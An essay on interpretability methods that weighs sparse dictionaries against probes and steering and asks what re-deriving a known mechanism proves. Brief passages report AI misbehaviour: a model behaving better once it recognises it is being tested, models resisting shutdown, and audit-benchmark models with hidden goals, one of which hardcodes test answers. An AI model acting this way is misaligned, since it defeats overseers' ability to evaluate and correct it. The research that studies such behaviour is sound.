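# Reproducing a known mechanism and discovering it unaided: hindsight in interpretability research

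## Sparse dictionaries, cheaper methods and what re-derivation means

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its main tools since 2023 has been the sparse dictionary, a large set of directions learned without labels. Combining a few of these directions at a time approximately rebuilds the model's internal activity. Researchers credit dictionaries with revealing mechanisms inside language models that nobody had proposed. Critics have reproduced many of these findings with simpler tools, such as a small classifier, a prompt or a search through the training data. Some conclude that the dictionary was unnecessary, but the critics already knew what to look for when they reproduced the findings.

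Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to train a detector for harmful requests, using harmful examples from a benchmark called HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and questions. In their March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe checking which dictionary entries best told the two sets apart. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at the data and found that only the Alpaca examples included questions. A detector trained on this data could have scored well by detecting question marks, so they cleaned the data.

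They doubted that they would have noticed this using only simple classifiers (probes), unless they had read the data by hand. But they added that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on other datasets by running a probe over ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

Kantamneni and colleagues saw this as part of a pattern they describe in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, in which a dictionary result looked promising but its advantage disappeared after they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the probe mostly moved the credit from one interpretability technique to another. Smith and colleagues wrote that with more time they could plausibly have found the flaw without a dictionary, though they only speculated that the probe trick would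 have worked on their own data.

A re-derivation obtains a known result by a different method. Knowing what the researcher must supply before each method starts helps us judge what a re-derivation can prove.

### How a dictionary works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector $\mathbf{x}$ for each token, a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is another vector in the same space, and the dot product of the two measures how strongly the activations point that way. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, and fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated concepts, so researchers can learn only a limited amount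 by studying them one at a time.

The usual dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes in activations and tries to output the same activations again. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. In slightly simplified notation, theirs computes

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

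Each $i$ is a latent, one entry of the dictionary. Its activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero or positive, because the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and its direction is $\mathbf{d}_i$. The sum $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the attempted reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\right]$$

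The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Neither term refers to any concept. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

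The result is only an approximation. The largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents. On a typical token, fewer than 300 were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

A transcoder is trained the same way, except that it learns to produce the output of a later layer from the activations of an earlier one. Its latents therefore describe a step of the computation, which makes transcoders attractive to people tracing mechanisms.

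Latents have no labels after training, so researchers name them by reading the texts that activate them most. For one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, these were passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the concept is reliably present when the latent is active and whether changing the latent changes the model's output accordingly. Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually does it. It compares texts with high activation to texts with low activation and proposes what the first group shares. A second pass marks new texts for that concept, and the label is scored by how well those marks match the latent's actual activations.

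So the concept enters at the end. The researcher still makes many choices beforehand, including the layer, the training text, the size of the dictionary and $\lambda$, and must also decide which latents to look at. In the question-mark case, Smith and colleagues did not supply the idea of question marks, but they did supply two labeled datasets and ranked the latents by how well each one separated the two datasets.

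### The cheaper methods and what each one needs

The cheaper methods in this section are those that need no trained dictionary. The most common is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The researcher names a property, collects texts that have it and texts that lack it, and fits a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)$ is near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses the name and the labels before training the probe. The trained probe can still respond to something other than the named property, so its highest-scoring texts are sometimes surprising.

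Difference of means is a cruder method that subtracts the average activations over one set of prompts from the average over another. It requires no fitting, but the researcher has to write two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. A commenter on the report by Smith and colleagues recalled experiments from 2023 in which the resulting vectors worked well both for classifying text and for changing a model's behavior, while directions from linear probes worked well only for classifying.

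Changing behavior in this way is called steering. While the model runs, the researcher replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$ and watches the output. The researcher chooses the direction $\mathbf{v}$, the strength $\alpha$ and what change would count. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's team in December 2025, describes a good example. Anthropic's existing alignment tests had found a misbehavior rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Dictionaries did no better than this simple steering vector. But people had theorized about evaluation awareness for years, so the researchers already knew which direction to build.

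Prompting needs no access to activations. When some models resisted being shut down partway through a set of math problems, the DeepMind team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. They then stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, and the model complied every time. The researchers supplied a question and the wording of a test, and drew their hypothesis from the model's own text.

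Searching the training data requires access to that data and a query. Marks reports that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline in an "auditing game", where researchers looked for a goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. The DeepMind team cautions that a small fraction of the data the players received consisted of obviously suspicious documents, which might not be present in a real case.

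Probes, differences of means and steering are usually targeted methods, which test a hypothesis someone already has. Sparse dictionaries are an untargeted method, which returns candidate hypotheses. Prompting and data search can be either, depending on how open the question is.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that first circulated in 2025, defend dictionaries with a closely related distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In the first kind of task, the researcher starts with a concept, such as "sycophancy", and then detects it or steers toward it. In the second, the researcher is looking for the concept, as when someone asks what makes people click on a headline. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher cannot say beforehand which concept answers the question.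 The concept itself may be familiar. For example, an editor may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues use the distinction to reconcile two bodies of evidence that seem to conflict. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on dictionary latents did not beat those built on the raw activations. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Wu and colleagues covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the dictionary at detection, and prompting and fine-tuning both beat it at steering. In all of these tests the experimenter named the concept first. Peng and colleagues find the results unsurprising, because a reconstruction loses information, which puts a classifier that uses it at a disadvantage, and because developers have already trained models to follow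 instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat.

The positive results come from tasks where the method has to output the concept. One method for generating hypotheses trains a dictionary on representations of texts, selects the latents that predict some outcome, and has a language model label them. It produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model, topic modeling or counting word sequences did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. In another example, a study of how a model adds 36 and 59, transcoder latents suggested that the model combines a rough estimate ("about 40 plus about 50") with a separate computation of the final digit.

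This evidence is thinner than the negative evidence. The headline study has the same five authors as the position paper. The addition study is good, but Peng and colleagues report no attempt to discover the same thing by other means for comparison. They say only that such routes are hard to forecast. Their better argument is that an unreliable latent makes any detector built on it unreliable, whereas a researcher who uses the latent only as a source of hypotheses will find out when testing them.

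The distinction matters for re-derivation because discovering a mechanism changes the task of finding it again. The two-track route was a finding of the addition study, but anyone who now trains a probe for it specifies the concept first. Peng and colleagues expect methods that need less compute to outperform dictionaries on tasks of that kind. Defenders of dictionaries should therefore predict that re-derivation will succeed, so a success can't by itself count against them.

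The distinction classifies tasks, so it doesn't prove that dictionaries are needed either. A method that takes little compute may turn out to be good at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues trained their probe on labels, and its highest-scoring texts still revealed problems in the data that the labels did not cover.

### The 2025 decision and the argument since

DeepMind's harmful-request detector was a known-concept task of this kind. Probes on the raw activations were close to perfect, even on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Classifiers that used only a handful of latents did nearly as well on familiar data but worse on new data. The team had expected these classifiers to hold up better on unfamiliar attacks, since they would have less room to learn spurious patterns in the training data. This result, together with failures elsewhere,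 led the team to deprioritize dictionary research, though it kept dictionaries as a tool for exploratory debugging.

The team trained both kinds of classifier on data it had already cleaned with the dictionary's help, which complicates the result. If trained on the original data, the winning probes would presumably have picked up the question marks, as Smith and colleagues say.

In the exchange that followed, the interpretability researcher Tom McGrath objected that unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that dictionaries remained promising for finding "unknown unknowns", but that this was a much weaker claim than the original hopes for them, which included a complete and crisp decomposition of what a model represents. He told Marks that most of the impressive applications were in hypothesis generation and discovery,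 and that he was unsure whether this should be the field's central focus. Marks put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in hypothesis generation and discovery. He saw more value in overseeing what a model is thinking when no dataset isolates the thought in question. Another participant doubted even the weaker claim, since nobody had shown that dictionaries generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training beforehand.

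The two sides have since moved closer on what dictionaries are for. By December 2025 the DeepMind team was calling them a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, adding that a purpose-built dataset works better once there is something clear to study. That is nearly Peng and colleagues' position. Anthropic still develops dictionaries, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new variant that works on whole conversational turns.

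*Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts's 2026 annotations to his own rap song about the dispute, challenges the claim that sparse dictionaries discover a model's concepts. Potts, who is at Stanford and was one of the researchers behind AxBench, argues that a dictionary has a fixed number of latents while the number of possible concepts is probably infinite, and that nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most important ones. If a concept doesn't appear, one can't tell whether the model lacks it or the dictionary missed it. He also thinks researchers introduce supervision by adjusting the setup until they see what they expected. He estimates that the computing alone would cost $210,000 to $350,000 to reproduce Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries, and says that thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models might cost less than one large dictionary.

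The cost comparison is weaker than it looks, because a million probes need a million named concepts, and the dispute is about whether the right one would be on the list. The point about missing concepts seems right, but it affects only what we can conclude when a dictionary lacks a concept, not when it contains one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a different worry. It reports that the usual quality measures are too weak to separate dictionaries that have learned real features from ones that exploit random structure. If so, a high interpretability score is poor evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the model uses. The verdict on known concepts has also become less settled, since a 2026 reply to AxBench reports that dictionaries can beat the simple baselines at steering after all.

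### Detecting, explaining and finding

Much of this argument conflates the claims that a method requiring few resources can detect a mechanism, can explain it, and would have found it unaided.

Detection is the easiest to establish. A researcher who already knows what to look for can train a probe on labeled examples and test whether it sorts new ones correctly. Success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 built up a rich catalogue of information present in models, and cautions that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence.

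To explain a mechanism, researchers have to identify the internal steps that produce the behavior and test them by intervening. A simple method can sometimes do this. If adding a difference-of-means vector produces the behavior and removing it stops the behavior, that is causal evidence obtained without a sparse dictionary. But it may still leave out most of the steps. For example, we would learn little about the two tracks a model uses for addition from a vector that makes it add badly.

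The claim that a cheap method *would have found* the mechanism means that researchers who had only that method, and did not know the answer, would have found it with a stated amount of time and money. Neither a very accurate probe nor a clean intervention establishes this, because in both cases somebody had already chosen the target.

The question marks are easy to detect with a text search and easy to explain, since one set of texts had questions and the other had none. Smith and colleagues gave two rather different answers in the same report about whether they would have found the flaw without a dictionary, and none of their experiments shows which is right. Confirming a finding is easier than making it, mainly because someone who trained a probe on the old data today would start with a single suspicion, whereas the team had faced every way in which two collections of text can differ.

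## Why confirming a finding is easier than making it

The usual argument against reading too much into a re-derivation runs as follows:

1. The people who re-derived the finding used the finding to choose their target.
2. If a method succeeds on a target that somebody supplied, the method can detect that target.
3. Discovering the target also requires somebody to propose it.
4. So the success does not show that the cheap method would have discovered the target.

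The conclusion follows from the premises. How much it matters in a given case depends on whether the premises hold there and how hard it was to propose the mechanism.

Philosophers of science made much the same distinction in the first half of the twentieth century. They called how someone comes to think of a hypothesis the "context of discovery", and how people then test and defend it the "context of justification". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery*, most philosophers of science came to regard only justification as part of their field. Karl Popper wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge".

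Popper's position fits re-derivation well when the goal is to check whether the question marks were really there. It then makes no difference who or what noticed them first, and a second method that also finds them makes the finding more credible. But defenders value dictionaries as a source of hypotheses, and that claim depends on where the idea came from.

Researchers also have far better tools for testing ideas than for coming up with them. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) describe hypothesis testing as highly formalized and hypothesis generation as largely informal. They studied how judges decide whom to jail. An algorithm given only the pixels of a defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. This showed that something about the face mattered, but not what it was. To get hypotheses,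 they had to build a further procedure in which people interact with the algorithm. In *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 language models with deliberately hidden behaviors, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) likewise remark that checking a hypothesis is easy but generating the right one is hard.

Peng and colleagues point out that once a researcher has named a concept, they can label the data for it directly and no longer need the dictionary's activations. The confirmed finding then rests entirely on labels and ordinary statistics, so a reader who sees only the final analysis could easily conclude that the dictionary wasn't needed to make the finding. This helps explain why people underrate the generating step afterwards.

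### What a known answer saves

Suppose that a behavior has 10,000 possible explanations, all equally plausible beforehand, and that each test checks one of them. Telling a researcher the right one gives them

$$\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3 \text{ bits}$$

of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Most of it goes on narrowing the field. Getting from 10,000 explanations to ten takes about 10 bits, and picking the right one of those ten takes only 3.3 more.

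If a behavior has 10,000 possible explanations and only one is right, a researcher who tests them in an arbitrary order will need about 5,000 tests on average to find it. Someone repeating the finding needs only one, because they already know which explanation to test.

Tests can also give wrong results. If each test has a 1% chance of passing a false explanation, a search through the whole list yields about 100 false hits along with the true one. A second, independent test of the same quality would leave about one false hit, so the researcher would have even odds of picking the true explanation. It takes a third test to raise the odds to about 100 to 1. Someone repeating a published finding doesn't need to repeat this search. They start with a hypothesis that has already passed another team's checks, so a single pass at the 1% level looks convincing.

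Investigating false hits can easily take longer than the search itself. Suppose each test takes a minute of computing and each hit takes a researcher half a day to investigate. Then 5,000 tests take about three and a half days of computing, while the fifty or so false hits they produce take 25 days of a researcher's time. Faster computers would shorten only the testing.

All these figures depend on the explanations being equally plausible, which they almost never are. People try the likely ones first. If the right explanation was fifth on the researcher's list, knowing the answer saves four tests, whether 9,995 others ranked below it or ten million. In general, an answer at rank $r$ saves $r-1$ tests. Learning the answer also provides less information if the researcher already thought it likely. If they had given it probability $p$, learning that it is right provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, or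 three bits if they had given it one chance in eight.

The difficulty of finding a mechanism depends more on how many hypotheses a researcher would try before the right one than on how many are possible. Peng and colleagues describe dictionary users as looking for the right concepts "out of intractably many possibilities". That is true, but it is also true of a mechanic listening to a car engine, who will usually have the right idea within a few guesses.

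Their own examples probably differ enormously in how readily someone would guess them. In the headline task, other researchers had already studied the effect of negativity without a dictionary, so it must have been among somebody's first guesses. At the other extreme, Peng and colleagues cite a comparison of two sizes of the language model OLMo2, in which dictionary latents revealed that the larger model is better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". It is hard to imagine archaic spelling among anyone's first thousand guesses about how two models differ. The question marks seem closer to the headline case, because punctuation is a fairly obvious thing to compare once someone has decided to compare surface features, which Smith and colleagues apparently had not.

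How highly a hypothesis ranks depends on who is ranking it and when. The original rank is hard to reconstruct later because people who know an answer tend to remember it as more obvious than it was.

### How much a success should change our minds

Let $D$ be the claim that the cheap method would have found the mechanism unaided, and let $R$ be a successful re-derivation by someone who knows the answer. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

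$$\frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(\neg D \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R \mid \neg D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which success should multiply the odds of $D$. If the method would have found the mechanism unaided, it will presumably also work when the answer is known, so we can set $P(R \mid D) = 1$. Suppose that knowing the answer lets re-derivation also work 80% of the time on mechanisms the method would have missed. The likelihood ratio is then $1/0.8 = 1.25$. Someone who gave $D$ a probability of 30% before hearing of the success should now give it 35%.

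The 80% is an assumption, and the result is quite sensitive to it:

| Chance of success on a mechanism the method would have missed | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 31% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 35% |
| 50% | 2 | 46% |
| 20% | 5 | 68% |

A critic can therefore produce strong evidence this way only with a re-derivation that people who know the answer usually fail at. A probe that separates two sets of labeled examples is far too easy to produce to meet that standard. A full account of the intermediate steps, obtained without a dictionary and tested by intervening on each step, would come much closer. Critics weaken their evidence when they try probes at every layer, with several sets of labels, and report the best result, because the extra attempts make success more likely whether or not $D$ is true.

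Repeating the exercise on more findings helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are ten dictionary findings, each with a 30% chance that a cheap method would have found it. Before any re-derivations, we expect that a cheap method would have found three of them. If critics then re-derive all ten, and the 80% figure holds throughout, we should raise that estimate only to about three and a half.

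A failed re-derivation is stronger evidence than a successful one. People sometimes bungle experiments, so suppose we allow a 2% chance of failing on something the method would have found unaided. Failure then has a likelihood ratio of $0.02/0.20 = 0.1$ and lowers the probability of $D$ from 30% to about 4%, whereas success raises it only to 34%. The failure carries about 3.3 bits of evidence and the success about 0.3. If we instead assumed that $P(R \mid D) = 1$, a single failure would bring the probability of $D$ to zero.

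A researcher can discover a mechanism only with a method that is able to detect it. Someone who already knows the answer can choose the right examples, look in the right layer and stop at the right moment. If the method still fails with that help, an unaided researcher would have had little chance of finding the mechanism with it. Success is weak evidence that the method could have found the mechanism unaided, because success was likely whether or not it could. With the original numbers, the chance of success was 86% before anyone ran the experiment.

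So critics and defenders should both want to see the failed attempts. If a probe, a difference of means and a dozen prompts all failed to recover a mechanism that the researchers already knew, a paper reporting those failures would be better evidence for dictionaries than complaints about hindsight. It would still leave open whether another simple method could recover the mechanism, because $D$ concerns only the methods people tried.

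Failures also need careful interpretation. In the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, one participant argued that using the same layer for every task had hurt the dictionary classifiers, since a model may represent different concepts cleanly at different layers. A critic who trains an ordinary probe at the wrong layer can fail for the same reason. Even if a probe trained to detect a mechanism scored badly, an unaided researcher might have found the mechanism another way, such as by reading the passages that scored highest on a probe trained for something else.

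The asymmetry applies to dictionaries as well. On the harmful-request task, classifiers built on latents did much worse than ordinary probes. Nanda told Marks that he would have been happy with a slightly worse result, but that a gap this large implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept or because the dictionaries were bad. This inference from failure on a known target has the right form. A commenter pursued the first possibility, suggesting that the model might use a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. The dictionary would then have found the model's concept instead of the one the experimenters were looking for. The objection seems fair, although it would be more persuasive if someone had shown what the model's own concept is.

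### Did the critics really start from the answer?

The argument doesn't apply when critics chose their target independently of the finding, as they sometimes did. For example, the target of the steering vector for evaluation awareness didn't come from a dictionary. Some methods that need little compute return their own candidates, so the argument doesn't apply to them either.

More often the critics use part of the answer. They may know which layer to look at, which prompts produce the behavior, or merely that there is something to find. Each of these supplies some of the 13.3 bits. Being told which of ten equal groups of hypotheses contains the right one supplies 3.3 bits and cuts the average search from about 5,000 tests to about 500. Even a researcher who never looked at the published mechanism may therefore skip most of the search, because the experimental setup has already narrowed it.

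Researchers studying machine discovery ran into this problem decades ago. Around 1980, Herbert Simon and his colleagues wrote BACON, a program that looks for regularities in tables of data, and it re-derived Kepler's third law of planetary motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard objection that such a program can't determine for itself which data are relevant, which quantities to relate or what form of law to look for. BACON showed that simple rules of thumb can get from the right table to the right law, but Kepler also had to work out what belonged in the table.

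### Detectability, and where hindsight doesn't matter

Even a successful probe may not prove that the target is detectable, because a probe can respond to something that merely accompanies the target. The commenter who recalled the 2023 experiments said that the linear probes had mostly fitted spurious correlations. A critic who trains a probe on the two-track addition mechanism might end up with a detector for large numbers. So a re-derivation should include examples where the target occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or the reverse. Without such examples, it may not have reproduced the original finding.

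In other cases the claim gives the dictionary too much credit, because its users also knew what they were looking for. Marks gives an example from his own work on Bias in Bios, a dataset for predicting people's professions from their biographies, where a classifier can wrongly rely on gender. His team used a dictionary to remove this dependence. The part that impressed him was that people who already know about the dependence can remove it without labeled data that isolates gender. He isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering it. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the dictionary method would work on harder cases.

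He was right to accept it, because both methods started with the same knowledge and did the same job, which makes the comparison fair. The argument from hindsight applies only to claims of discovery. When someone credits a dictionary with detecting, steering or removing a concept that everybody could already name, and a simpler method does equally well, that is straightforward evidence that the dictionary wasn't needed.

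### Where else a proposal could come from

Discovery requires someone to propose the target, but the proposal doesn't have to come from the method. A researcher using a probe can draw on papers, conversations with colleagues and observations of the model misbehaving. $D$ should therefore be the claim that this researcher, using this method, would have found the mechanism.

Strange behavior is an obvious source of ideas. The philosopher Norwood Hanson thought discovery follows a pattern he took from C. S. Peirce, in which someone meets a surprising fact, notices that it would be unsurprising if a certain kind of hypothesis were true, and so has reason to pursue hypotheses of that kind. This is roughly how the DeepMind team arrived at its guess about the models that resisted shutdown. In *AuditBench*, some hidden behaviors, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary answers, and an AI investigator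 reliably identified them just by chatting with the model. For a behavior like that, the right hypothesis is one of the first an investigator would consider, even before looking through a dictionary of the model's features.

A well-known gap in Hanson's pattern is that it describes why a hypothesis deserves attention once someone has it, but not how anyone comes up with it. Usually several hypotheses would make the same fact unsurprising, and some mechanisms produce nothing surprising at all. For example, nobody who sees a model add 36 and 59 and get 95 would have a reason to suspect that it computed the sum along two parallel paths.

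Some explanations may not be on the list. John Stuart Mill thought that besides the rival hypotheses scientists consider, there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The philosopher Kyle Stanford developed this worry into a historical argument called the problem of unconceived alternatives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Mechanics went from Aristotelian to Cartesian to Newtonian to contemporary theories. Stanford argues that at each stage the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories, but scientists hadn't yet thought of them. He infers that our best present theories probably also have equally well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of.

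If Stanford is right, evidence can support a theory for generations before anyone proposes it. In such a case, a researcher could test every candidate on a list, whether it has 5,000 entries or many more, and still not find the answer, because it isn't on the list. This is a strong reason to treat proposing a hypothesis as a separate difficulty from testing it.

Stanford's argument applies only in part to interpretability. He is writing about fundamental theories that differ radically from their predecessors, whereas anyone can conceive of a question mark. When researchers miss a familiar concept of the kind Peng and colleagues call "unknown", they have overlooked it, and a checklist or an afternoon spent reading the data can often help them find it. The more alien a model's mechanisms are, the better Stanford's argument will fit. The published examples are mostly not very alien, and researchers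 can describe them in a phrase. That may reflect what models contain or what people manage to label.

Whether a simpler method "would have found" something depends on whether we mean one team or the whole field. Critics of Stanford draw a similar distinction when they object that individual scientists may fail to think of an alternative without science as a whole failing to. Ruhmkorff, in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers two replies to this objection and finds both lacking. When Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks, they were talking about one team on one project. A whole field with the same probes and three more years would have a much better chance, so it is consistent to believe that the team needed the dictionary but the field did not.

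### What follows if the argument succeeds

If every premise holds in some case, the critic's success is very weak evidence, and the probability of $D$ stays near its initial 30%. The argument only removes a piece of evidence against the dictionary, so anyone who claims that the dictionary was necessary needs other evidence.

The dictionary's finding the mechanism first is weaker evidence than it seems that the dictionary was needed. Unless other people were looking for the same mechanism with simpler tools at the time and failing, the order mainly reflects which tool the researchers chose. Some defenders of dictionaries object that re-deriving a mechanism with a simpler tool doesn't show that the tool would have found it unaided. By the same standard, the original discovery doesn't show that a simpler tool would have missed it.

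Critics can also fall back on the more modest claim that a result was discoverable. The philosopher Thomas Nickles used "discoverability" for a way of justifying a result by reconstructing a path to it from things already established, whether or not anyone originally took that path. According to the encyclopedia's entry on discovery, the reconstruction shows that researchers could have reached the result *had they known what is known now*. A good re-derivation does this for a mechanism, which is valuable because it makes the finding more secure and gives later researchers an easier way to look for the same mechanism in other models. But an unaided researcher doesn't have the later knowledge that Nickles's account requires.

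### The dictionary's user has to search too

Users of a dictionary still have to search it for the relevant latent. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary has about 34 million latents, so picking out one takes about 25 bits, nearly twice what it takes to pick one of the 10,000 explanations. Researchers narrow the search by choosing a prompt and looking at which latents are active, rather than reading all 34 million labels. Fewer than 300 latents fire on a typical token, which leaves only about 8 bits to supply by reading. The dictionary makes this reduction possible, but the researcher still chooses the prompt, and with it the behavior to investigate and the place to look.

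The narrowing still leaves a mixed set of concepts. Peng and colleagues' list from a dictionary trained on speeches in Congress includes tax cuts for the wealthy and the national debt, but also North Dakota and people named Katie or Kathryn. A statistical filter can pick out the latents that predict some outcome, but somebody then has to decide which of those are worth following up, using the same background knowledge as a researcher with a probe.

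These choices are unusually easy to see in the dictionary tool that Sheshadri and colleagues built. It runs 50 generic prompts through the model, reads one particular layer and takes the top 50 latents at each token. A language model then discards the positions where those latents don't share a theme. The team reached this design by trial and error on 12 development models whose hidden behaviors they knew, judging each version of a tool by whether its output was informative about the true behavior. In their best-known success for dictionaries, the tool helped an AI investigator notice a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it. The development set had included that behavior with that kind of training. The investigator didn't know the answer, but the people who tuned its tool did, so the experiment had some of the advantage that critics have when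 they re-derive a known finding.

Even a relevant latent is only a hint. In 1840, William Whewell called the lucky fact that sets off a scientific insight "only the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed". One of the benchmark's models secretly hardcodes the answers to test cases when a programming problem is impossible. The dictionary tool returned directly relevant latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigators read them and asked the model some general questions about puzzles and coding, but did not discover the hardcoding.

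## What the re-derivations of rhyme planning took from the original finding

While studying a short rhyming poem, researchers at Anthropic found latents that clearly contradicted the explanation they had set out to confirm. At least four groups have since looked for the same mechanism in other models, two of them without any dictionary. All four knew the original result, so we can compare what they took from it with what they found for themselves.

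### The carrot and the rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, finishes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could do this in two ways. It could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then picking a last word that rhymes and makes sense. Or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads there. The researchers expected improvisation, and wrote in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published the same day, that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

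Their dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. Each latent reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer. The researchers worked backwards from the word "rabbit" in the output, calculating how much each active latent had contributed to it. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph. They expected one path for rhyme and another for meaning that met when the model chose the last word. Instead, an important group of latents was active on the newline token between the two lines. Latents for the sound of "it" had activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line.

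An attribution graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so the researchers intervened on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also suppressed the latents for both words while injecting a "green" latent from another poem, and repeated this at different tokens, one at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

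They traced the word "like" to find out whether the plan also shaped the middle of the line. The "rabbit" latents promoted latents for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

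This is good evidence of planning, but it is limited. The comparison of token positions used a single poem. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, perhaps because the transcoder lacked latents for some words or because the model doesn't always plan. More generally, their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

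The researchers supplied the task, the prompt, the output word to trace and both hypotheses. They did not point to the newline or suggest that the model would already represent two candidate words there.

### Steering without a dictionary

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues, including Nanda, started from the Haiku study and asked whether much simpler techniques could show planning in many models. They point out that outsiders can't repeat the original experiments because Haiku is a closed model, and that training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest model takes days on an expensive processor.

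They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light", and had another Claude model write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these to build steering directions and kept 20 for testing. To move a poem from family $A$ to family $B$, they computed a difference of means:

$$\mathbf{s}^{(l,i)}_{A\to B} = m\left(\bar{\mathbf{x}}^{(l,i)}_{B} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{(l,i)}_{A}\right)$$

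Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}^{(l,i)}_{A}$ is the average activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ over the training lines of family $A$, and the multiplier $m$ is 1.5. They added this vector at a single token, either the newline or the last word of the first line, and let the model write the second line. They sampled 50 second lines for each test line and did this for 20 pairs of families in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

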